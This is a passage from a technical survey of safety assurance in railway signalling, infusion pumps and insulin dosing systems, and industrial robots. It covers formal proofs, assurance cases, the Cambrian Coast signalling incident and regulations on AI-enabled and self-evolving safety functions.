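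The supplier therefore attaches the condition that whoever changes the wheels must enter the new diameter. The company that builds the unit into a train must either show in its own safety case that it meets the condition, for instance by recalibrating the unit automatically against markers on the track, or pass the condition on. If passed on, the condition ends up in the railway's maintenance instructions. The guide to EN 50129 from the European committee for electrotechnical standards (CENELEC, 2009) shows how to classify these conditions and manage the "exported constraints".

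The railway rules are more explicit than DO-333 about who must take responsibility for an assumption that the supplier can't justify. Handing over that responsibility works only if the supplier recognises the assumption and writes it down as a condition of use, and if the railway can meet that condition.

An independent safety assessor reviews the safety cases before the railway accepts them. According to EVS (2023), the Estonian standards body, the current software standard also requires the assessor to confirm that the developer correctly determined the scope of a later software change. The scope matters because only one clause of the standard applies to a minor change to an existing system, while the whole standard applies to a major one.

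### The Flushing line's book of assumptions

Line 14's proof starts from a software specification. CLEARSY worked one level higher, at the system level, for New York's Flushing line, where Thales was installing communications-based train control. With this kind of control, each train calculates its position and reports it by radio, and trackside computers send back a limit that the train must not pass.

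The main property that CLEARSY proved concerns "protection zones". At every moment, it must be possible to assign each train a stretch of track such that

- the train is inside its zone and would stay there under its own braking;
- the zone contains only locked switches and no obstacle except the train;
- no two zones overlap.

If this is always true, trains cannot collide with each other or derail on a moving switch. The words "under its own braking" exclude the case where a train stays in its zone only because it has hit something. The proof is by induction. It shows that the zones are correct at the start and that every event that extends, shortens or splits a zone leaves them correct.

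The main product was not the proof but a "book of assumptions" in plain English. For each assumption, it gives a precise definition, the experts who may validate it, a way to derive tests, and an example of what could happen if the assumption were false. The assumptions that Sabatier and Burdy describe include these:

| Subject | Assumption | Why it needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The brakes deliver a guaranteed minimum force even with the worst brake failures and wheel slip | The train calculates its stopping distance from this force |
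| Track | The database gives the gradients correctly, within limits | A gradient can double the stopping distance |
| Equipment on the train | The computer's constants match the train's brakes and mass | Maintenance or refitting could change either |
| Sensors | The two axles that measure speed never slip together | The computer would misjudge speed and position |
| Staff | After restarting a failed train manually, the operator drives by sight to the next signal | The automatic system no longer protects that train |

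CLEARSY's team identified the assumptions by inventing scenarios in which trains would collide. For each scenario, the team asked the designers why it could not happen and turned the answer into a precise statement. Experts from CLEARSY, Thales and New York City Transit discussed the results in conference calls for about four hours every two weeks. This informal stage took half the total effort, the formal models and proofs took a third, and writing and checking the documents took the rest.

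Sabatier and Burdy give an example of what this precision can reveal. When a signaller cancels a route, the signal turns red, but the switch beyond it stays locked long enough for an approaching train to stop. If the train has already passed the signal, the track equipment detects it and the route stays locked. This seems to cover every case, because a train is either before the signal, where the driver can see the signal, or beyond it, where the equipment can detect the train.

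In practice, the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and detection begins slightly after it. Suppose these distances are 3 m and 2 m. If a train stops with its front in that 5 m gap, the equipment does not detect it, and the driver cannot see that the signal has turned red. When the delay runs out, the switch unlocks, and the driver, who last saw a green signal, may set off towards the switch.

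The formal stage can also reveal problems that discussion misses. In one of CLEARSY's train control projects, it showed that a train rolling backwards briefly as its motors cut out could disrupt the braking calculation. Nobody had checked whether the slopes on the line were steep enough for this to happen, though they probably were not.

Some assumptions are not strictly true. An axle with brakes but no motor should never turn faster than the train is moving, but it could briefly turn faster if the train slowed sharply on a slippery rail. The experts judged such cases unrealistic. A collision must occur less than once in 10⁹ hours (about 114,000 years), so an assumption whose failure could cause a collision must also fail less often than that. Sabatier and Burdy stress that engineers still need a conventional analysis of failures and their probabilities.

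The Flushing proof also leaves out the software code and the internal design of the interlocking, the system that controls switches and signals, so it complements a software proof. According to ter Beek and colleagues, Alstom needed both kinds of proof for its Urbalis 400 train control system. The B proof had shown that the software matched its specification, but not that the specified algorithms kept trains apart, so Alstom and CLEARSY built a second model that linked the calculated zones to the trains' real positions.

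The regulations offer less guidance on how much such a proof should count as evidence. EN 50128 recommends formal methods for software. CLEARSY's project page, *System level formal (proof based) verification for the cbtc*, describes the Flushing proof only as "an element for the safety assessment". On the Flushing line, CLEARSY worked closely with the designers. For a later project on the Culver line, the independent assessor, Battelle, hired CLEARSY, according to CLEARSY's *New York City Metro* (2020). Working for the assessor gives the proof team more independence, but working with the designers helps it learn early which assumptions are realistic.

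### Lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

In October 2017, the signalling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales lost its temporary speed restrictions because of an unwritten assumption. Since 2011, the lines had used a pilot version of the European signalling system, which shows drivers their permitted speed on a screen in the cab. A computer called the radio block centre sends trains their speed limits. Signallers enter temporary restrictions at a terminal, and a separate server passes them to the radio block centre.

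RAIB reconstructed the failure using a replica in a French laboratory. Late in the evening of 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it met a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory. The server was supposed to send them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped. The same part sent updates to the terminal, which therefore went on displaying the restrictions as loaded, with green flags.

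The signallers had to compare the display with a printed list and then press a button to reopen the line. The display matched the list, and the software wrongly enabled the button. The next morning, three trains ran over the line without any driver reporting a problem. The driver of the fourth reported a fault after passing through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Nobody was hurt, but the restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning. Someone who can see 150 m along the track has 18 seconds to cross if the train is travelling at 30 km/h, but less than 7 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

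The designers had built the server to SIL 2, although the signalling had to manage speed restrictions to SIL 4. The signallers' visual check was supposed to compensate for this shortfall, but that required the display to be independent of the upload, and a single fault caused both to fail. The server's runtime monitors checked every half second that its links to the terminal and the radio block centre were working. Both links were working, but no monitor checked the part of the program that connected them, and that part's error message appeared on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

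RAIB found that neither the system requirements nor the software requirements explicitly required separate data paths. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain developed the program, probably without knowing that the safety argument depended on this separation. The hazard log did require the display to match the data in the radio block centre, but the test assigned to that requirement did not show that the two would always match.

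The investigators also criticised the safety justification. The server had no generic product safety case, and its supplier, Ansaldo STS, relied instead on documents from a French high-speed line that was still under development. The French project later moved the restrictions to permanent memory for operational reasons, which happened to remove the weakness there, but the Welsh system kept the old design.

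The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a concern of the most serious category because it had not seen a full assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that its French client had not required a product safety case, and supplied that client's review of the wider system. The assessor then closed the concern. RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case, or an equivalent, would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, said that a product safety case would have been impossible because the server used commercial hardware and software. RAIB also thought that the client, Network Rail, probably lacked the experience to review the requirements rigorously enough.

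A proof that the server's code met its requirements might not have helped, since the requirements did not mention separate paths. A system-level proof that the line never reopens without its restrictions would have needed either a second path or the assumption that one part of the program never stops. An expert would have had good reason to refuse to validate that assumption. The incident also shows a limit of stopping the trains, the preferred recovery function on railways. The stop was safe, but the restart put the line back into service in an unsafe state.

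A corrupted database probably caused the server's fault, but staff had deleted the evidence while restoring the service. At first, they had to re-enter all restrictions by hand after each restart and send a test train over the line. Later, they checked the upload with a separate data logger, an independent source of information that the display had not provided.

Since May 2022, the restrictions have been stored in permanent memory that meets SIL 4. In the regulator's closing letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) explains that tests played no significant part in the claim for the new software's integrity, because tests cannot guarantee that software works. The claim rests on compliance with the three European standards, which another body assessed and which is evidence about how the developers worked. The stronger reason for confidence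 is that the new design no longer depends on the signallers' check.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The standards have changed since Line 14 and the Cambrian project. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) introduced EN 50716, which replaces EN 50128 and a separate standard for software on trains. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the new standard keeps the recommendations on formal methods and puts more emphasis on modelling. They say EN 50128 will remain in effect until all of Europe has adopted EN 50716.

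CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), a new edition of EN 50129, followed in May 2026. Its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *EN 50129:2026* (2026), lists a structured safety case, cybersecurity and guidance on programmable circuits among the contents. BSI's *Railway application* explains that the new edition does not necessarily apply to equipment that railways have already accepted, but does apply to modifications as far as is reasonably practicable. Old safety cases can therefore stay in force for decades, whatever assumptions they contain or omit.

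Railway operators have also begun to use proof themselves. RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, first tried formal verification of interlocking software on Line 3bis in 2009, alongside the usual tests, before using it in production on Lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Between 2024 and 2026, the model checker S3 verified a family of RATP's relay-based interlockings. Since 2023, SNCF, the French national railway, has had the same tool applied to new interlockings from two competing suppliers, Hitachi and Thales, and that work was still under way in 2026. However, ter Beek and colleagues report that industrial use of the original B method has declined outside railways, partly because it needs scarce expertise.

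A draft amendment to EN 50716, EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), would clear up misunderstandings about the standard's provisions on AI but leave its fundamental technical requirements unchanged. One reason it gives is that there is still little standardisation of AI for safety-critical uses.

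## Infusion pumps and automated insulin dosing

An infusion pump delivers a drug or liquid food to a patient at a programmed rate, and a software fault can cause a fatal dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears pumps for sale, asks manufacturers for a written safety argument and expects the pump to check itself while it runs. It does not ask them to prove anything about the software.

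The FDA began asking for the argument after repeated pump failures. It received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps from 2005 to 2009, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths among them. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. A report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and American hospitals and clinics had more than two million pumps. But the FDA saw the same problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many came from poor design. In one pump, a fault called "key bounce" occasionally registered a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 ml per hour could have set the pump to 100.

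Until then, the FDA had mostly dealt with pumps case by case. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) reported that Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, called the initiative the agency's first action across an entire class of devices. The FDA published draft guidance and planned to turn it into a binding regulation, but the final version, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), contains only recommendations.

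To sell a new or modified pump, a manufacturer normally has to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which includes being as safe. The FDA expects most new pumps to differ enough from older ones to need evidence of this, and recommends presenting that evidence as a safety assurance case. A manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

### What goes into a pump's assurance case

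The guidance divides a case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pump warns staff of a blocked tube before the patient comes to harm. The pump keeps pushing against the blockage, and an alarm sounds when the pressure reaches a set level. If the tubing stretches to hold an extra 0.5 ml before then, the alarm takes 6 minutes at a flow of 5 ml per hour but 5 hours at 0.1 ml per hour. In its argument, the manufacturer therefore has to explain which delays are acceptable for which drugs and patients. The evidence might be tests at the lowest flow rate with the tubing that hospitals will use. The manufacturer also has to address the risk that the stored 0.5 ml enters the patient at once when somebody clears the blockage.

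The FDA names four hazards that every case should address: errors in the amount or timing of delivery, delivery of the wrong substance, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shock. It lists dozens of possible causes, from memory leaks to pets that damage the pump. The lists are examples, and the manufacturer has to look for further causes in its own design. A traceability analysis links each hazardous situation to at least one control that the manufacturer has tested in the final device. The FDA also recommends a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the search for hazards was complete.

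The FDA counts the patient, the user, the network and the surroundings as parts of the pump system. An alarm that a nurse would hear in a quiet ward may be useless in a noisy one, or in the home of a patient who has muffled the speaker. The manufacturer has to justify relying on an alarm and address false and missed alarms. Many pumps also check the programmed dose against a library of limits for each drug. If the limits don't suit the treatment, staff have to bypass them, and if they do this often, they stop reading the warnings. A proof that the check works as specified would not reveal this problem.

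Safety controls can also cause harm. The FDA, drawing on the work of MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, asks what would happen if a control failed to act, acted unsafely, acted too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. For example, a pump might shut down whenever it detects air in the line. If the drug is maintaining the patient's blood pressure, shutting down on a false detection could be more dangerous than a small bubble.

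The FDA asks for static analysis of all the software, in which a program searches for errors without running the code. Manufacturers have to run performance tests on the complete pump system. For each known bug that remains, the manufacturer has to explain why the bug could not cause harm and show that it searched for similar bugs elsewhere. A proof would be admissible, since the FDA's guidance accepts deterministic arguments and analysis as evidence. But unlike DO-333 in aviation, the guidance sets no terms on which a proof could replace a test.

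### Objections to assurance cases

One complaint about assurance cases is their cost, since they can repeat much of what a manufacturer must already keep in its risk management file and software records. The FDA replies that a case can take any format and reuse existing risk management work, and that building it alongside the device may avoid expensive corrections to a finished design. This saving is plausible for a new pump, but it is less help to a manufacturer making a small change to an old pump that has no case, because the FDA recommends writing one for that pump too.

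A more serious objection is that people who write safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, a criticism made by both Rushby and Leveson (2011). The FDA's hazard lists and the confidence case partly counteract this, since the manufacturer cannot simply leave out an awkward hazard on the list. But the manufacturer also writes the confidence case, and a team that has overlooked a hazard may sincerely argue that its search was complete.

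The FDA's use of reports from pumps in service is a better safeguard, because the manufacturer does not select the reports. If a case assumes that users will notice a low battery, and reports on similar pumps describe users who did not, a reviewer has grounds to reject the argument. The FDA also tells manufacturers that a fail-safe feature does not exempt them from reporting malfunctions. Without that rule, a fault could go unreported until the fail-safe failed to catch it.

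Leveson also objected that hardly anybody had tested whether safety cases work better than the alternatives. The FDA did run a trial of assurance cases before it completed the guidance, according to its *Safety Assurance Case* (2014). The same document lists the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* guidance among the accomplishments, but issuing guidance does not show that patients are safer. Comparing adverse event counts from before and after 2014 would not show whether assurance cases helped either, because pumps, their numbers and reporting habits all changed. A fairer test would plant faults in the evidence, give it to reviewers with and without a written argument, and compare how many faults they found. Support for assurance cases in medical review still rests mainly on the reasonable idea that gaps are easier to see in a written argument.

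### Twenty requirements out of 97

The FDA's own software researchers wanted stronger evidence. On its pump software research page, the FDA explains that reviewing how developers work gives only "indirect insight" into software quality, and that a complete system can be tested comprehensively only if it is very simple. Its laboratory therefore worked with universities on the Generic Infusion Pump project, which produced models and safety requirements that any manufacturer could adapt.

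*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2011) describes building a working pump from one of these models. Three of the seven researchers worked for the FDA. The device was a patient-controlled pain pump, which delivers a steady base dose, plus an extra dose, or bolus, when the patient presses a button. The researchers translated the part of the model that controls the infusion into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The result had more than 50 states and 100 transitions. They used the model checker UPPAAL to verify requirements, including that "No bolus dose shall be possible" while the pump runs its start-up test.

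The model satisfied every requirement they checked, but they could check only 20 of the 97:

| What the researchers could do | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement in logic and verify it | 20 | The pump raises an alert if someone pauses it for more than t minutes |
| Write it in logic, but not verify it without a more detailed model | 23 | After a fault, the pump stops in the middle of a stroke |
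| Check it only on the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| None of these, because it was vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow should be "minimal" |

Some of the 20 requirements changed meaning when they were translated into logic. One required the start-up test to take no longer than t seconds. The model did not contain the test's individual steps, so the researchers instead verified that the pump raises an alarm if the test takes longer. Another requirement forbids a bolus while the pump is "alarming". The formula printed for it includes only the alarm for an unknown drug, so a proof of that formula by itself would not cover the alarm for an empty reservoir.

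A tool then generated C code from the verified model, and Kim and colleagues ran it on hardware from a used pump. The code was generated for a closed system, with the patient and the hardware inside the model, so they had to write "glue code" by hand to connect it to a real clock, buttons and motor. The proof did not cover the glue code or their earlier manual translation of the FDA's model. They therefore tested the pump against the model and concluded that model checking cannot completely replace testing.

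### Connecting the proof to a patient

A pain pump can meet all its requirements and still kill a patient who is unusually sensitive to opioids, because an overdose suppresses breathing. In *Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*, Murugesan, Sokolsky and colleagues studied a system that adds a blood-oxygen sensor and an interlock that stops the pump when oxygen falls too low. They proved that if blood oxygen drops below 90%, the pump eventually stops. They also proved that the patient then recovers, provided nobody restarts the pump while the patient is in danger.

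These proofs used a very simple model of the pump, so the researchers had to show that a detailed design would behave the same way in the relevant respects. They did this with assume-guarantee contracts, which give each component a conditional guarantee. The guarantees of smaller components must together establish those of the larger component they form. Seven properties of the whole pump depended on 11 properties of its software, which in turn depended on 21 properties of three software components.

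The simple pump always delivered at least the base dose unless it received a command to stop. The detailed pump also paused for an empty reservoir, air in the line or a dozen other conditions, so this guarantee did not initially hold for it. The researchers added the assumption that none of these conditions occurs without a stop command, and left a human reviewer to decide whether this was acceptable. It probably is for preventing an overdose, since an unexpected pause only reduces the dose, but it is not acceptable for pain relief.

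Other assumptions are harder for a reviewer to approve. The analysis represents the patient with a simplified model of how a drug spreads through the body, but real patients vary widely in their sensitivity. The word "eventually" sets no deadline, although a patient who has stopped breathing needs a timely response. The tools also calculated with exact fractions, whereas most software rounds its numbers, and Murugesan and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch can make the analysis unsound.

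The proofs remained research partly for these reasons and partly because the FDA never gave manufacturers a regulatory incentive to repeat them. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* suggests only that manufacturers may find it helpful to compare a design with the reference model before submitting it. A manufacturer that did so would have to model its own pump, justify every difference from the generic one and still run the usual tests.

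### Three insulin devices with matching requirements

The FDA's rules for automated insulin dosing come closer to using assumptions and guarantees, but they don't require proofs. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it.

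Different companies may make the three parts. The FDA authorised the first sensor for such combinations in 2018 and the first pump and controller in 2019. Each authorisation created a category of device with its own "special controls", which, unlike the 2014 guidance, are legally binding. According to T1D Exchange, older glucose sensors had to go through the FDA's more demanding premarket approval process. A manufacturer can now clear a part by comparing it with an earlier one in the same category. The FDA published the three sets of controls as regulations in 2022:

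| Part | What the manufacturer has to show | What the part depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (21 CFR 862.1355) | Accurate readings, no significant gaps in the data, no use beyond the approved wearing time | A user who can apply and use it correctly |
| Controller (862.1356) | Suitable doses in clinical use, safe treatment when data are missing or out of range | A sensor and a pump that meet its specifications |
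| Pump (880.5730) | Accurate delivery, timely detection of blockages, safe treatment when the connection fails | Compatible insulin and valid commands |

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) defines the sensor's guarantee numerically. A clinical study must show with 95% confidence that, for readings from 70 to 180 mg/dl, more than 70% are within 15% of a laboratory measurement and more than 99% are within 40%. If a person's true glucose is 120 mg/dl, most readings should therefore be between 102 and 138, and nearly all between 72 and 168. The study must also have no readings above 180 when the true value is below 70. That error would be especially dangerous because the controller might give more insulin to someone whose glucose is already too low.

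The sensor in the tank example was always accurate to 2 cm, but the guarantee here is statistical and does not limit how errors cluster. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a 1% error rate allows about three bad ones. These may do little harm if they are scattered, but in a row they could leave the controller relying on bad data for a quarter of an hour.

The controller's manufacturer has to specify how well the connected sensor and pump must perform, and explain how it will ensure that they do. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the controller may connect only to sensors and pumps cleared in the matching categories, unless the FDA accepts another type. These rules resemble the application conditions that railway suppliers attach to their products, but the FDA does much of the compatibility checking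 itself. The companies also have to agree on who will handle complaints and investigations. Both the controller and the pump have to log commands, malfunctions and lost connections, which makes it harder for one manufacturer to plausibly blame another for a wrong dose.

The FDA requires clinical data on how the controller performs in the people who will use it, and labelling that lists the exact combinations of devices. It does not infer the safety of the whole system from mathematical contracts, in which each part's guarantee satisfies the next part's assumptions. The evidence for safety therefore comes from tests and trials, while the interface rules make it easier to replace one part without starting again.

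### Losing the sensor signal

Most of the runtime checks concern data that are missing or impossible. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified limits. The pump must also detect hazards such as blockages within a "clinically relevant timeframe" at every programmable rate, so manufacturers can't ignore the long detection delays at low flow. If the pump loses contact with the controller, it must maintain safe treatment, and the FDA gives the example of returning to a preprogrammed rate.

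This fallback is a recovery function like those in aircraft, but it cannot simply stop the pump. Stopping usually keeps a train safe, but a person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for hours can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can cause hypoglycaemia, dangerously low glucose that may lead to unconsciousness. MobiHealthNews reported that when the FDA authorised the first controller, it listed both conditions among the remaining risks, along with wrong calculations and lost connections.

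The Omnipod 5 system limits automated insulin delivery when it stops receiving sensor data. A clearance letter from the FDA (2025) describes a control algorithm that runs on the pump, so the link most likely to fail is the one to the sensor. According to a summary published by Innolitics, after 20 minutes without sensor data, the system switches to a limited mode that delivers no more than the preprogrammed background dose. It returns to full automation when it receives a valid reading.

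The preprogrammed dose rests on an assumption about how much insulin the patient needs. Suppose the dose is 1 unit per hour, but exercise has halved the person's need to 0.5. Two hours at the preprogrammed rate would deliver 1 unit too many. If each unit lowers the person's glucose by 50 mg/dl, the excess could take a healthy level of 110 down to 60. A lower rate would protect this person but could harm someone who was ill and needed more insulin than usual. No fixed rate is safe for everybody at all times, so the fallback is a temporary measure that gives the user time to notice and take over.

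Some controllers automate only one part of insulin dosing. The FDA's *Product Classification* lists software that suspends insulin at set glucose thresholds and later resumes it. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers a related product, Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology, which has no user interface and depends on a compatible pump or app to display its warnings. A safety argument that relies on those warnings also relies on the other device displaying them and on someone seeing them.

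A false but plausible reading is harder to deal with than a missing one. If the sensor reports 200 mg/dL when the true value is 90, the data arrive on time, the resulting dose may be within the permitted limits, and none of these checks fails. The system has no independent measurement to compare with the sensor's. A user who feels unwell may provide one by checking with a finger-prick meter, but a user who is asleep may not.

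In September 2023, the FDA issued broader guidance on "physiologic closed-loop control", which covers devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. It recommends that manufacturers plan for fallback modes, sensor faults, users who trust the automation too much, and differences between patients. It also discusses computer models of patients for testing controllers. The FDA had already accepted such a model in 2008, when it allowed a simulator developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova to replace animal trials of insulin controllers. A simulator can cover many more situations than an animal trial, but its results are evidence only about patients like those it simulates.

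### Planned changes and AI-enabled devices

When a manufacturer changes a controller's software to improve it after clearance, the change can invalidate the evidence for the controller. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

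Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, a predetermined change control plan for an AI-enabled device should describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. For an insulin controller that uses a learned model to predict glucose, the plan might allow retraining on data from a new sensor. The protocol would specify the data, the tests and the results that the new version must achieve before release. The existing approval would not cover a version that fell short of those results, or an extension to young children if the plan did not mention them.

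A change control plan depends on tests that the FDA has agreed to in advance, whereas run-time assurance in aircraft relies on a trusted monitor that stays the same. The plan's reliability is therefore limited by how well those tests can expose a fault in software that does not yet exist.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that manufacturers describe how they developed the model, which data they used and how well it performs in different groups of patients. It also encourages plans to monitor performance after release, because patients and equipment change. This monitoring can reveal over weeks or months that a model has become less accurate, but it does not protect a patient from the next wrong dose, as a dose limit in the pump might. The draft does not call for formal proof.

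## Industrial robots and driverless vehicles

Stopping is normally safe for a factory robot, as it is for a train, so the main problem is deciding when to stop. Robot arms used to work behind fences. Under "speed and separation monitoring", the fence is replaced by a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot stops before that person can reach it. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which includes a way to calculate the necessary distance.

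### The protective separation distance

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, set out the formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

S = H + R + B + C + Z

S is the protective separation distance. H is how far the person moves before the robot stops, R is how far the robot moves before its brakes act, and B is its braking distance. C is how far a hand or foot can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

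Suppose a robot moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 s. Suppose also that C and Z total 0.2 m.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (H) | speed × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot before braking (R) | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
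| Robot while braking (B) | ½ × 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowance (C + Z) | | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m | 1.65 m |

This is a conditional proof that the robot will be stationary before the person arrives, provided that it starts to react when the person is 1.09 m away and every figure is right. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), designers use 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace, when the sensor does not measure the person's speed. But people in factories sometimes run. If somebody ran at 3 m/s towards a robot set for 1.09 m, and the errors used up the whole allowance, the two would meet after about 0.23 s, while the robot was still moving at more than half its original speed.

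The robot's own figures matter just as much. The same survey describes a robot arm that moves at 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 s over 50 mm, with a separation distance of 0.236 m before any allowance for the sensor. But braking at a constant rate from 5 m/s over 0.1 s would take 250 mm, which would raise the separation distance to 0.436 m. The 0.236 m figure holds only if the arm loses most of its speed almost at once, and an engineer would want to measure that with the heaviest load the arm will carry.

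### Reducing unnecessary stops

A robot that stops whenever somebody walks past produces very little, so engineers look for ways to shorten the separation distance it needs. One way is to slow the robot as people approach. With the same brakes, the robot in the table would need only 0.69 m at half speed. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes workplaces where a laser scanner monitors two fields. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to a person's distance when somebody is in the outer field, and stops when somebody enters the inner one.

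The same paper proposes recording where people go and using the record to redesign the fields. The record can show that a field covers a busy walkway and causes needless stops. It can't justify a shorter distance on a side where nobody has walked so far, because a visitor might walk there tomorrow.

Himmelsbach and colleagues want the robot to distinguish people from automated trolleys, since hitting a trolley costs only money. They used thermal cameras, which detected a person up to 4 m away and let the robot keep working as a trolley passed. But the safety argument then rests on a new assumption, that the camera never mistakes a person for a trolley, and clothes and helmets hide much of the body's heat. An ordinary scanner doesn't need this assumption because it stops the robot for any obstacle.

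Other methods calculate every position the robot and the person could reach in the next moments, and stop the robot only if those positions overlap. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that such methods let a robot continue with a person only about 0.2 m away. The methods require continuous measurement of the person's position and posture, which demands much more of the sensor than detecting that something has crossed a line.

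### How reliable the monitor has to be

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, ISO's main robot standard, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compare it with the 2011 edition in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the layout. For example, an arm that can safely move foam may be dangerous if it moves knives.

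The standard sets the required reliability of safety functions by robot class. Class I robots weigh at most 10 kg, push with at most 50 N and move no faster than 250 mm/s. Their safety functions need performance level b (on the machinery industry's scale from a to e) or SIL 1. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions need level d or SIL 2.

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by a maker of robot controls, lists three ways to meet the higher requirement. The manufacturer can use a level d design of Category 3, which the 2011 edition already required, or a SIL 2 design that still works after one hardware fault. Alternatively, it can show that a SIL 2 design has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. According to ELE Times, the committee debated for years before agreeing on that number, which is slightly below the middle of the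 range that SIL 2 allows. That rate is hard to achieve without duplicate hardware.

At that limit, one monitor would fail dangerously about once in 258 years of continuous operation, and a company with 1,000 of them could expect about four such failures a year. Most would injure nobody, since a person would also have to approach before anyone noticed the fault. The failure rate does not account for the person's speed, so a monitor with its distance set to 1.09 m could fail to protect someone who runs, even if it never malfunctioned.

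The standard does more to uphold the other assumptions. Software must generate a checksum for its safety settings, so a technician can tell if somebody has changed 1.09 m to 0.9 m. ISO (2025) has a separate clause on verifying those settings. The new edition also defines safety functions that limit the robot's stopping time and distance. With such a function, the robot enforces the 0.3 s as a limit, whereas previously it was a measurement from the day of installation.

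### Safety functions that learn

A laser scanner applies a fixed rule, but a camera system that recognises people may depend on a neural network. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, says such products will come under a new Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an outside body must assess. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning.

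Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a category gets onto this list only if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of suitable standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk. Both conditions plausibly apply to learned safety functions. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, adds that the risk assessment must cover how a self-evolving machine will behave after its sale. The machine must also store data each time its safety software makes a decision.

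The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning in service, or could also include the far more common systems that developers train once and then freeze. On the narrow reading, a frozen network that decides whether a person is in front of a robot could avoid the compulsory outside assessment, although it is as hard to specify as one that keeps learning. The broad reading would include that network and a very large number of other products.

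The rule on later changes has a similar gap. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or new measures for stability or strength. If a factory retrained its camera network and made it worse at recognising people, the change might require none of these measures and so might not count as a substantial modification.

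Machinery was going to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, which has specific rules on training data and quality management. In June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a simplification law that removed this overlap (press release, *AI Act*, 2026). In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules yet and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Until then, manufacturers can follow the standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani reply that a standard can explain how to meet a legal duty but can't create one. They are right about the law, although products that count as self-evolving will still require outside assessment.

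### A safe distance between cars

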